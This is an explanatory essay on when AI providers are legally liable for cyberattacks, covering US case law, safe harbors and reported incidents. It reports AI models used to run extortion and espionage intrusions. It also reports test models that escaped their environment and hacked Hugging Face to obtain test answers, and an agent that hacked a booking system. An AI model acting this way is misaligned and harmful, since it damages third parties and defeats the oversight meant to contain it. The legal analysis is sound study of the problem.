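# When AI Providers Should Be Legally Responsible for Cyberattacks by Their Users

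## What cyber misuse of AI looks like and who could be held responsible

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of work on request, including writing and testing software. Some people use them to break into other people's computers, which is a crime in most countries with or without AI. Courts and legislatures have not settled when the company that supplied the model is also legally responsible for the damage.

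The provider is the company that develops a general-purpose model and offers it to others, as a service or as a download. Downstream cyber misuse means that someone outside the provider uses the model to attack computer systems without permission. The provider cannot simply train the model to lose this ability, because the ability is dual-use, meaning it has both lawful and harmful uses. For example, a hospital's security staff and a gang that plans to extort the hospital would both want a model that finds flaws in the hospital's software.

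The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. It drew on security analyses by AI companies, which are also the potential defendants. The public knows about misuse largely from what these companies have found and chosen to publish.

### From provider to victim

Two more parties usually stand between the provider and the victim. An application builder puts the model inside a product, such as a coding assistant or an agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision), and a user gives that product instructions. The victim typically has no contract with any of them, so must rely on general law rather than terms of service. Sometimes the provider sells directly to the user, without an application builder. There may also be another party, such as a cloud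 company that runs the model on its own machines.

Any of these companies could be sued. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior argued that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that customers might also sue the breached company over their exposed data, and that several defendants could then bring claims against one another, as a shop does when it seeks compensation from the manufacturer of a faulty product.

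How much a provider can do about an attack depends on where the model runs. If the model runs on the provider's servers, every request passes through them, so the provider can keep records, screen requests automatically, have staff read the suspicious ones, refuse to answer, and close the account. Together, these measures make up misuse monitoring. The provider sees what the user types and what the model does in reply, but it seldom knows who owns the targeted network or whether the owner has agreed to a security test. If users reach the model through another business's application, the provider may see a single account for requests from thousands of people it doesn't know.

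Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model. Once a user has a copy, the provider cannot see their requests or cut off their access, and the user can retrain the model to refuse less. The provider's control is limited to what it decides before release: what to train the model on, how to test it, and whether to publish it. Attackers who want to avoid monitoring can switch to these models, which may limit what liability achieves.

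### Two attacks through a hosted model

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from organizations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) lists health care, emergency services, and government and religious institutions among at least 17 targets. Anthropic's longer *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) places all the attacks within a single month. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in ransom notes, and more in some direct demands. The model worked inside victims' networks and made decisions that a gang's senior members would once have made, such as which data to take and how much to ask for. A person directed the operation throughout. Anthropic gave no percentage for the model's share of the work, but it judged that AI let one operator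 have the effect of a whole criminal team.

Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. It then began building an automated screening tool for this kind of activity and passed technical indicators to the authorities. It did not publish how it detected the criminal or how much time passed between the first misuse and the ban, which are the first two facts a lawyer for one of the 17 organizations would want.

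In a smaller case from the same disclosure, another criminal used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built working versions without the model. Claude's contribution was therefore large, but the buyers who carried out attacks with the ransomware may never have used Claude themselves.

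The second major case came in November 2025, when Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed an operation against roughly 30 organizations to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. The estimate is based on the speed and volume of requests, which no human team could have matched, so it is a better measure of how much the model did than of how important that work was. The model also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its output.

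This time Anthropic did explain how the operation was exposed. The activity went on for so long that it triggered detection in mid-September. Over the next ten days the company determined the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with authorities. Ten days is quick for an investigation, but during that time Anthropic knew of an attack in progress and had not yet found every account behind it. It does not say whether any intrusions happened in that period. The company also acknowledged that it can see only the use of its own model, so it could not see what the attackers did with other tools.

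### When the provider's own agents do the hacking

People outside Anthropic chose the victims in all of these cases. In July 2026, however, models built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked another company without being asked to. OpenAI (2026) reports that it was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and ran the test without the automated filters that guard its public products. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face independently detected the intrusion and stopped it.

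Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. LASST alleges in its complaint that about 700 AI agents took part in the hack of Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law and brings the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law. It seeks a court order against further unauthorized access, but no damages. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST has to show a loss of its own, and it says the hack forced it to divert staff and money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's attorney general sued separately on November 16, alleging that OpenAI endangered the public (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

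A provider is easier to hold responsible in a case like this than after an attack by a user, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. No criminal user was involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI chose the task, ran the models and left the filters off, so a court will find that it made most of the human decisions that led to the break-in. California has also barred providers from blaming the software, under a statute known as AB 316 that has been in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the statute's central rule, which is that a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

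The same statute, AB 316, would do much less for the victim of a user's attack, because the provider would blame the user, a human who chose to commit a crime. The law still allows a defendant to argue that its conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share responsibility, as Independent Tribune notes.

Responsibility is still hard to prove. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and several law firms have told clients that no court has yet decided how to find intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion. LASST's claim under California law focuses on the people behind the test. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (deliberately avoiding the truth). The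 court has to decide whether switching off safeguards before a hacking test amounts to either. Criminal charges appear even harder to prove. In *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026), some legal experts said that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden without evidence that anyone designed the models to hack other networks.

Some incidents fall between the two kinds. Axios reported that a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The man made the request but had no criminal plan, and the provider was not testing the agent. In downstream cyber misuse, strictly defined, the user means to break in, and this deliberate wrongdoing makes the provider's responsibility hard to establish.

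### What liability is for, and the forms it takes

The two main purposes of civil liability are to compensate injured people by making someone else pay for the harm, and to deter harm by giving that person a reason to prevent it. In principle, liability should fall first on the attacker.

In practice, victims of computer crime rarely get either from a lawsuit against the attacker. Anthropic publicly refers to the August extortionist by a tracking label, GTG-2002, and a hospital cannot serve court papers on someone it cannot identify. Attackers often work from countries that will not extradite them, and they take payment in cryptocurrency that is hard to seize. A person who already risks prison has little more to fear from a civil judgment. State-sponsored groups are backed by governments, which have broad immunity in other countries' courts. So victims look for a company connected to the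 attack that they can identify, locate and collect money from. But being able to pay does not make a provider liable. A case against it also needs a reason to hold it responsible, such as its failure to take a cheap precaution, and the law has several tests for whether such a reason exists.

Criminal liability is the hardest to establish because the state must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and serious offenses usually require a guilty state of mind. Selling a subscription to someone who later turns out to be a thief does not meet that standard. Secondary liability is responsibility for helping or encouraging another person's wrongdoing, as a getaway driver does. It can be criminal or civil, and it depends largely on what the helper knew and intended.

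Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care when the law requires it. Because the claim rests on the provider's own carelessness, the victim need not show that the provider wanted the attack or sided with the attacker, but must show that reasonable precautions would have made a difference. Legal experts told Independent Tribune that civil claims over autonomous break-ins would most likely rest on negligence, and that each new incident makes it easier to argue that the next was foreseeable. The same reasoning applies to misuse by users, and a dozen lawsuits already allege that ChatGPT contributed to deaths and other harm outside computer security.

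Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm however careful it was. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, hesitantly compared AI models to tigers, telling Tucker that an owner who puts no lock on the cage is responsible for what the tiger does. Blaming the owner for the missing lock is a negligence argument. The common law has traditionally held tiger owners strictly liable, even if the cage had a good lock. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

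Product liability makes the maker of a product pay for harm caused by a defect in it. Courts focus on the product rather than the company's conduct, and ask whether the design was unreasonably dangerous or the warnings were inadequate. For some defects, the maker is liable even if it was careful, so product liability overlaps with strict liability, but the victim must still prove the defect. As with any dual-use product, it is hard to decide whether a model that helped a criminal is defective or simply did what a useful tool does.

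Public authorities impose regulatory fines to punish companies for breaking rules, often whether or not anyone was harmed. Fines can deter a provider, but the money normally goes to the state rather than to victims, such as a hospital hit by a cyberattack.

### The hospital case

A hypothetical case makes these forms of liability easier to compare. A criminal group uses its paid account on a hosted model to break into a hospital and lock the hospital's systems with ransomware. The hospital loses $20 million, and a patient is injured because the shutdown delays treatment. Nobody can collect damages from the group.

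The patient and the hospital could both sue, but their claims differ. The patient has a bodily injury, for which courts generally award damages more readily than for purely financial loss. The hospital has the larger financial loss, but it also ran the network that the attackers entered. The provider will ask whether the hospital's own security was good enough, and the patient could ask the same.

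In version A, the provider's monitoring did not flag the attack, and the provider did not know about it, or in legal terms had no actual knowledge of it. The plaintiffs would have to argue that the provider had constructive knowledge, meaning that the law should treat it as having known because it should have found out. That argument depends largely on what good monitoring could have caught. Failing to flag the attack does not prove that the provider was careless, since in the 2025 espionage campaign even a provider with a dedicated investigation team missed the attack until after the first intrusions.

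In version B, the system raised a flag and a human reviewer left the account open, so the provider had a warning and a chance to act on it. The parties could still dispute what the reviewer knew, because a flag may show only that a user was scanning a network, which honest security workers do every day. The reviewer's notes, the time spent on the decision and the company's instructions to its staff would all become evidence. Awkwardly, the plaintiffs would have this evidence only because the provider monitored its users.

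In version C, the user told the provider that it was an authorized security tester, and nobody checked. According to Anthropic, the extortionist of August 2025 and the state-sponsored group that autumn made much the same claim. Honest testers make it too. A provider can ask for proof through a trusted-access program, which gives verified security workers fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program after the July break-in. Checking takes time and shuts out some researchers who have no employer to vouch for them. The plaintiffs would reply that requesting one document from the hospital would have exposed the lie.

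## Liability only for providers that intend the misuse

One reply to the hospital's lawyers is that the provider never had a duty to check documents. On this view, the attacker is liable for the attack, and a company that supplied a general-purpose tool is also liable only if it meant to help. The US Supreme Court has moved close to this rule in cases about video recorders, social media, guns and internet access. Most criminal laws on hacking tools follow a version of it.

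### The argument for holding only the user responsible

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends this position in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* (2026). Lyons argues that liability should usually rest with whoever directly caused the harm, because the threat of massive damages for customers' misconduct discourages companies from building useful technology. The article is about copyright, but Lyons extends the argument to AI developers whose users misuse a model on their own initiative. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a broader version of the argument in 2024 while opposing a California AI safety bill, comparing a general model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb.

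Most people who ask a model to write or test code are doing their jobs, but the few who are breaking into networks need the same help. A provider that had to pay for the damage criminals cause would pass the cost on to its other users or make the model worse at security work, which would also hurt technicians who protect hospital networks.

A provider also cannot foresee what each customer will do. Like a phone company, it knows that some of its customers are criminals, but not which ones. OpenAI relies on this point in court. Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, reported that the widow of a man killed at Florida State University in 2025 was suing the company over advice that its chatbot allegedly gave the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit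 over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

Liability for mere knowledge would also make the provider police its customers. It would have to investigate them and judge evidence about networks it cannot see. It would tend to cut people off on suspicion, because the damages for wrongly leaving an account open could run to millions, far more than the subscription it would lose by wrongly closing one. Providers of hosted models already do some of this policing by choice, so the objection is to making them do it under threat of damages.

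### The video recorder and file sharing

The American doctrine behind this view goes back to *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Universal and Disney sued Sony for contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability in copyright law, because buyers of its Betamax home video recorder used it to copy broadcasts. The Supreme Court borrowed a test from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary product is not liable for buyers' infringement if the product is capable of substantial lawful uses. The Betamax met this test because people could lawfully record a program to watch it later. Sony won 5–4, but according to the law professor Tyler Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the justices had first voted 5–4 against Sony, until Justice O'Connor had second thoughts.

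In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), Grokster and StreamCast relied on that test as a defense. They distributed software that let people swap music and films directly, without a central index that the companies could police. The software had lawful uses, but the Court held that, under a rule called inducement, anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows. The companies had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that lost a similar case, and their advertising income grew as people used the software more. They had also made no attempt to filter out infringing files, though the Court added that this would not have been enough by itself. By the same reasoning, weak safeguards alone would not make an AI provider liable for inducement, but they would be evidence against a provider that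 also advertised to criminals.

### A nightclub attack and smuggled guns

The Court applied similar ideas to violent crime in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that allows suits against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by knowingly giving substantial assistance. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that the group recruited and raised money on their platforms, and had removed too little of its material.

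In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that social media companies had aided and abetted an Islamic State attack. The Court defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had treated the Islamic State much like any other user, and nobody alleged that the gunman had planned the attack on their platforms. The family also could not identify any duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service for illegal ends. The Court also reasoned that the less a defendant knew, the more it must have helped to be liable, and vice versa. That reasoning is more useful to plaintiffs, since a hosted model can give a user a great deal of help.

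Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court decided a suit in which Mexico accused seven American gun manufacturers of aiding dealers who sold to cartel traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had themselves knowingly broken the law. It alleged that they knew which dealers were corrupt and kept supplying them, failed to control how dealers sold, and designed some guns to appeal to cartels. The Court, again unanimous, held that an accomplice must take an active step to further a crime and intend to bring it about. An ordinary merchant who knows that some buyers will misuse the goods does not meet that test.

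Mexico had not named the corrupt dealers, or explained how manufacturers who sell only to wholesalers would know who they were. The justices also doubted that supplying known rogue dealers on the same terms as everyone else could ever be enough for liability. They contrasted the case with *Direct Sales* (1943), in which the Court had upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 morphine tablets a month, when the average physician needed no more than 400 weaker ones a year. It gave the doctor special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after federal officials warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. An AI provider might be in a similar position if its sales staff offered a ransomware gang a bulk discount after the FBI had warned the company about the gang.

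In a separate opinion, Justice Jackson added a democratic argument, criticizing Mexico for attacking practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (quoted in Howe 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). Someone could object in the same way if a jury punished an AI provider for skipping an identity check that no law required. The comparison is imperfect because Congress deliberately protected gun makers from such suits but has passed no similar statute for AI providers.

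### Cox v. Sony

The Court came closest to a pure intent rule on March 25, 2026, when it ruled for Cox Communications, an internet access provider, against Sony and other record companies. In 2013 and 2014 the record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices identifying accounts that had allegedly shared music illegally. Cox gave subscribers up to 13 strikes, beginning with polite requests. According to Ochoa, it terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement over the two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, because Cox had traced repeat infringement to specific accounts and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

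The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way, and that a plaintiff can prove this intent in only two ways. The plaintiff can show that the provider induced infringement by encouraging it through specific acts, or that it supplied a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, because it had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses. Knowing that particular subscribers were infringing was not enough to make Cox liable.

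Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the two routes to liability were too narrow. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third route, and would have let courts infer intent when a defendant acts knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow. In her view, Cox did not know enough to meet even that standard. Each notice identified a connection, which might serve a family, a university residence or a military base, so Cox could not tell who would infringe next. She also warned that the majority had made the copyright safe harbor obsolete, since access providers now had little liability to be protected from.

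The difference between the two opinions matters more for a hosted model than it did for Cox. A provider that reads an account's requests may know what its user is doing, even if it doesn't know the user's name. It would therefore have less of the uncertainty that protected Cox from liability under Sotomayor's approach, and sometimes none.

### How much of Cox applies to hacking

*Cox* is a copyright ruling. The Copyright Act does not expressly provide for secondary liability, and Thomas reasoned that courts should be slow to add to what Congress wrote. A hospital suing over ransomware would rely mostly on state tort law, which state courts develop themselves. Lyons concedes that the decision does not create a general requirement of intent for intermediaries. Even trademark law, a neighboring field, has a different rule. Ochoa points out that under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a manufacturer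 is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing.

General tort law gives plaintiffs broader grounds for suing. Many state courts follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law, which makes a person liable for substantially helping someone they know is committing a wrong. The American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d and Torts 3d* (2026) records that Justice Sotomayor cited the section containing this rule. *Taamneh* is probably a greater obstacle than *Cox* for a hacking victim, because the justices based it on a broad survey of aiding-and-abetting law, which state judges may find persuasive.

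*Cox* will still have influence outside copyright law. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Ronald Mann expects it to come up in disputes over "errant AI actors" that nobody intentionally designed to stray. Judges who would rather not extend *Cox* can find support even in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, where Cotropia and Gibson consider it a good decision on balance but say the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'".

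Lower courts have already found some exceptions. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a case in which authors sued the chipmaker NVIDIA over scripts in its general toolkit for building AI models, alleging that the scripts' sole purpose was to fetch a dataset containing pirated books. The judge let the claim proceed because the scripts could plausibly lack any lawful use, even though the toolkit had many. In another case, a photographer said that X, formerly Twitter, had ignored more than 100 notices about specific images, and the judge distinguished this from Cox's halfhearted warnings. Both judges had to assume that the allegations were true, so neither ruling settles much. But the NVIDIA case suggests that hacking victims could base their claims on one specialized component of an AI service instead of the whole model.

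### When supplying a hacking tool is a crime

Criminal law dealt with dual-use software long before it dealt with AI. More than 70 countries have joined the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Article 6 requires them to criminalize making, selling or distributing a program that its maker "designed or adapted primarily" for offenses such as illegal access or damage to data. The supplier is guilty only if it acts without right and intends that someone use the program for such an offense. The article exempts tools supplied for other purposes, such as authorized testing or protection of a computer system.

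The drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise. If they had covered only programs with no lawful use, prosecutors could almost never have proved a case. If they had covered every program a criminal might use, only their lack of criminal intent would have protected honest developers. The article does not cover a general-purpose model, because its maker did not design it mainly for crime. It could cover someone who retrained an open-weight model for break-ins and sold it to thieves, or the criminal who used Claude to build ransomware for sale.

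The United States joined the treaty but reserved the right not to apply parts of Article 6 to tools for damaging data or disrupting systems. Its prosecutors can use ordinary aiding-and-abetting law instead, as they did against Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer who wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Company help desks use such programs every day, and Huddleston told The Daily Beast in 2017 that NanoCore was a cheap version for honest users. He also said he disabled copies when he caught buyers hacking with them.

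But NanoCore could also steal passwords and turn on a webcam without the owner noticing. Huddleston advertised it for $25 and promoted it on a popular hacking forum between 2012 and 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *What is NanoCore?* He pleaded guilty later in 2017, admitting that he had developed, marketed and distributed malicious programs, according to SecurityWeek's *NanoCore RAT Author Pleads Guilty*. The Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* described the crime as selling the program to people who then used it to spy and steal. Huddleston received 33 months in prison.

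NanoCore was criminal because it had covert features, its developer marketed it to hackers, and buyers used it to hack. Its developer pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether any one of these would have been enough on its own. A mainstream AI provider sells through ordinary channels to mostly law-abiding customers and forbids hacking in its terms. WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised on criminal forums in 2023 as free of the usual restrictions, looks much more like NanoCore.

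Some criminal laws require less than intent. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offense to supply a program while believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer crime. Read literally, this could cover many sellers of security tools, so prosecutors are advised to consider whether a tool is on general sale through legitimate channels and has wide lawful use. Providers would therefore depend partly on prosecutors' restraint to avoid charges.

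*Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier wants criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, the plan includes heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring of the company. If the final law punished a company for its chatbot's conduct regardless of what its staff intended, it would abandon the rule behind the NanoCore prosecution.

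### A tool that takes part in the attack

Sony had no further involvement with a Betamax after selling it, whereas a hosted model runs on the provider's machines throughout an attack. Anthropic estimates that its model did most of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court described the social media companies as standing back and watching, a description that is hard to apply here.

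Joshua Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an AI agent is an actor in society and no longer a mere tool. It follows instructions from both the user and the developer, whose safeguards and background instructions remain in force while the agent works. Ben Anderson, writing about copyright in a New York University law journal, thought that the *Sony* rule might protect a model's developer only if it had no ongoing relationship with users. Oddly, this would make a company that published its model's files and had no further contact with users safer from liability than one that kept the model on its own servers, where it could fix faults and stop misuse.

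Defenders of the intent rule can reply that Cox was also providing its service during every infringement, since it carried the files. Lyons reads the decision as extending *Sony*'s protection to services whose providers could in theory monitor their customers. Ochoa thinks the majority failed to address the difference between a product and a service, because a service provider that learns of a user's plans must still decide whether to keep serving that user. Lyons's reading of the decision is better for copyright. The question remains open outside copyright, and carrying a file that someone else made is a smaller contribution than writing the code for a break-in.

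A stronger reply is that help, however extensive, does not prove intent. Krook cites an English case in which the court said that if someone announces a plan to kill another man's wife and the husband answers "oh goody", that is enough encouragement to make the husband an accessory, provided he intended to encourage the crime. The law does not recognize a guilty mind in a model, so a court cannot find intent in the software and attribute it to the company. It has to look at what people at the company knew and wanted.

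This reply works against a criminal charge but is weaker in a civil case. If a model carried out most of an attack, a plaintiff could cite the *Taamneh* passage on knowledge and assistance to argue that fairly modest evidence of knowledge should be enough. The plaintiff would still need some evidence that a person at the company consciously took part, and most attacks through a hosted model will leave no such evidence.

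### The hospital case under an intent rule

In version A, where monitoring flagged nothing, the provider wins easily. Its staff did not know about the gang, so they cannot have meant to help it. The plaintiffs might allege willful blindness, which can replace actual knowledge in some areas of law. Ochoa explains that in patent cases, a defendant is willfully blind only if it believes that wrongdoing is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The provider does not meet that test, because it ran a monitoring system to look for misuse.

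Version B is a closer case, because a reviewer saw a flag and left the account open. Under the *Cox* standard the provider still wins, as Cox did even though it had traced repeat infringement to particular accounts. General tort law would give more weight to what the reviewer understood. A flag that showed only a network scan would not be enough for liability. If the reviewer read a draft ransom note addressed to the hospital, recognized it and kept the account open, the plaintiffs would have a serious claim that the provider knowingly assisted the attack. No version of the intent rule would make the provider liable if the reviewer had only misjudged the evidence.

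In version C, the gang claimed to be authorized testers and nobody checked. If the provider's staff believed the claim, they thought they were helping with work that Article 6 exempts, so they did not intend a crime. That conclusion would change only if they suspected a lie and avoided asking for proof to keep the customer. Otherwise the hospital's complaint is that the provider was careless, which is a matter for negligence law. Under an intent rule, the hospital would bear its $20 million loss and the patient would have no claim against the provider, even if checking one document would have prevented the attack.

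## Safe harbors for platforms and proposed shields for AI developers

Judges developed the intent rule, and a state court hearing a hacking case can decline to follow it. A provider that wants firmer protection needs a statute. Since the 1990s, legislatures have given internet companies several safe harbors, rules that protect a company from liability, often only if it meets certain conditions. Legislators in Washington and Illinois have drafted similar rules for AI developers.

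Supporters argue that companies need to know the rules before they act. Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025) promised in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that her bill would create "predictable standards". Under negligence law, a jury decides after an attack whether the provider took reasonable care, so a company releasing a model today has to guess what a jury will expect several years from now, when attacks and defenses will have changed. A statute can list the necessary precautions in advance, which also makes the risk easier for insurers to price.

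Legal certainty is most valuable to companies that cannot afford a long lawsuit. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argues on the site's *section 230* page that the main benefit of that law, the best-known American safe harbor, is getting weak cases dismissed as early as possible. Google can pay lawyers for years to win such a case, but a five-person company that builds a coding assistant on someone else's model might have to settle.

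A safe harbor can also let a provider look for misuse without adding to its legal risk. As in version B of the hospital case, a provider's monitoring records can become evidence against it, which gives it a reason to monitor less. Two American courts gave online services the same reason in the 1990s.

### How Section 230 came to protect moderation

CompuServe, an early online service, carried Rumorville, a newsletter written by an outside company. A competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe for defamation. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York compared the service to a bookstore, which does not read everything it sells. The court held that CompuServe was not liable because it had not reviewed the newsletter before subscribers saw it and had no reason to know its contents.

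Prodigy, a rival service, exercised more control over its bulletin boards. It advertised itself as suitable for families, published rules for posts, screened them automatically for offensive words and let board leaders delete messages. An anonymous user posted a message accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, and therefore responsible for the post even if nobody at the company had noticed it.

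Together, the two rulings penalized moderation, because a service that checked some posts risked liability for all of them, while one that checked none had the same protection as a bookstore. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove this penalty, and Congress passed it in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act.

Section 230 is the best-known legal protection for online platforms. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* explains that if someone defames another person on Facebook, the person who wrote the post is responsible and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a defendant must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that the information came from someone else. A service that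 meets this test keeps its immunity even after a complaint. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled for AOL although the victim of a hoax had repeatedly asked it to deal with the posts.

Under a separate provision of Section 230, a service that takes down material in good faith because it considers the material objectionable is not liable to the person who posted it. A similar rule for AI would protect a provider from a security researcher who sued over a closed account, but not from a hospital that sued because the provider had failed to close an attacker's account.

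Congress attached no conditions to Section 230 immunity, so a service that ignores every complaint has the same protection from most civil suits as one with thousands of moderators. The immunity does not cover federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, and Congress wrote a separate, more demanding safe harbor for copyright.

### Notice and takedown in copyright law

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, enacted in 1998, protects several kinds of service, including internet access providers, search engines and companies that store files for users. The storage rules are the most useful comparison for AI because they set out what a company must do once it learns of infringement.

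Suppose a copyright owner finds an infringing video on a website and sends a notice to the site's registered agent. The notice must identify the work and the copy's location, and include a statement that the owner believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. The site must quickly remove the video and tell the user. If the user sends a counter-notice, the site restores the video after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. A site that follows these steps and meets the other conditions owes no damages for the user's infringement. It is also protected from the user's complaint about the removal.

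Even without a notice, a site must act if it knows about infringing material or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent ("red-flag knowledge"). It also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. But under the statute, a site does not have to look for infringement to keep its protection.

The service must also adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, tell its users about the policy and reasonably carry it out. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Cox, the access provider that later won in the Supreme Court, had not met this condition. Cox had a policy, but for a time it routinely reconnected customers it had terminated.

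Notice rules encourage companies to remove too much. Ignoring a valid notice can lead to damages, while a site usually loses very little by removing a lawful video, so many sites remove content before checking whether the complaint is valid. An AI provider would have the same incentive if anyone could report an account for hacking.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies a knowledge rule to every kind of illegal content. The Act's protections depend on what a service does with other people's information. Article 4 protects a service that only carries information, such as an internet access provider, if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or change its contents. Article 5 gives similar protection for temporary copies that speed up delivery. Article 6 covers hosting, meaning storage at a user's request.

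A host is protected as long as it does not actually know about the illegal activity or content. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it must quickly remove the material or block access to it to stay protected. General awareness that some customers break the law does not count as knowledge, but a precise notice can establish it if a careful host could tell from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the content was illegal.

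Article 7 addresses the problem Prodigy faced. A service does not lose protection merely because it investigates illegal content voluntarily, diligently and in good faith, but what it finds still counts as knowledge. A host that discovers stolen passwords in a customer's files and leaves them there is in the same position as one that ignored a complaint about them. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on these services to monitor what they carry or store, or to search for signs of illegal activity. Courts and authorities can still order a service to stop a particular infringement.

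The Act limits liability but does not create any for the underlying harm. Even if Article 6 did not protect the defendant, a hospital would still have to prove a claim under national law, such as German tort law.

### Who creates a model's output

All of these safe harbors protect companies that handle other people's material. A model's reply to a user is harder to classify, because the user did not write it.

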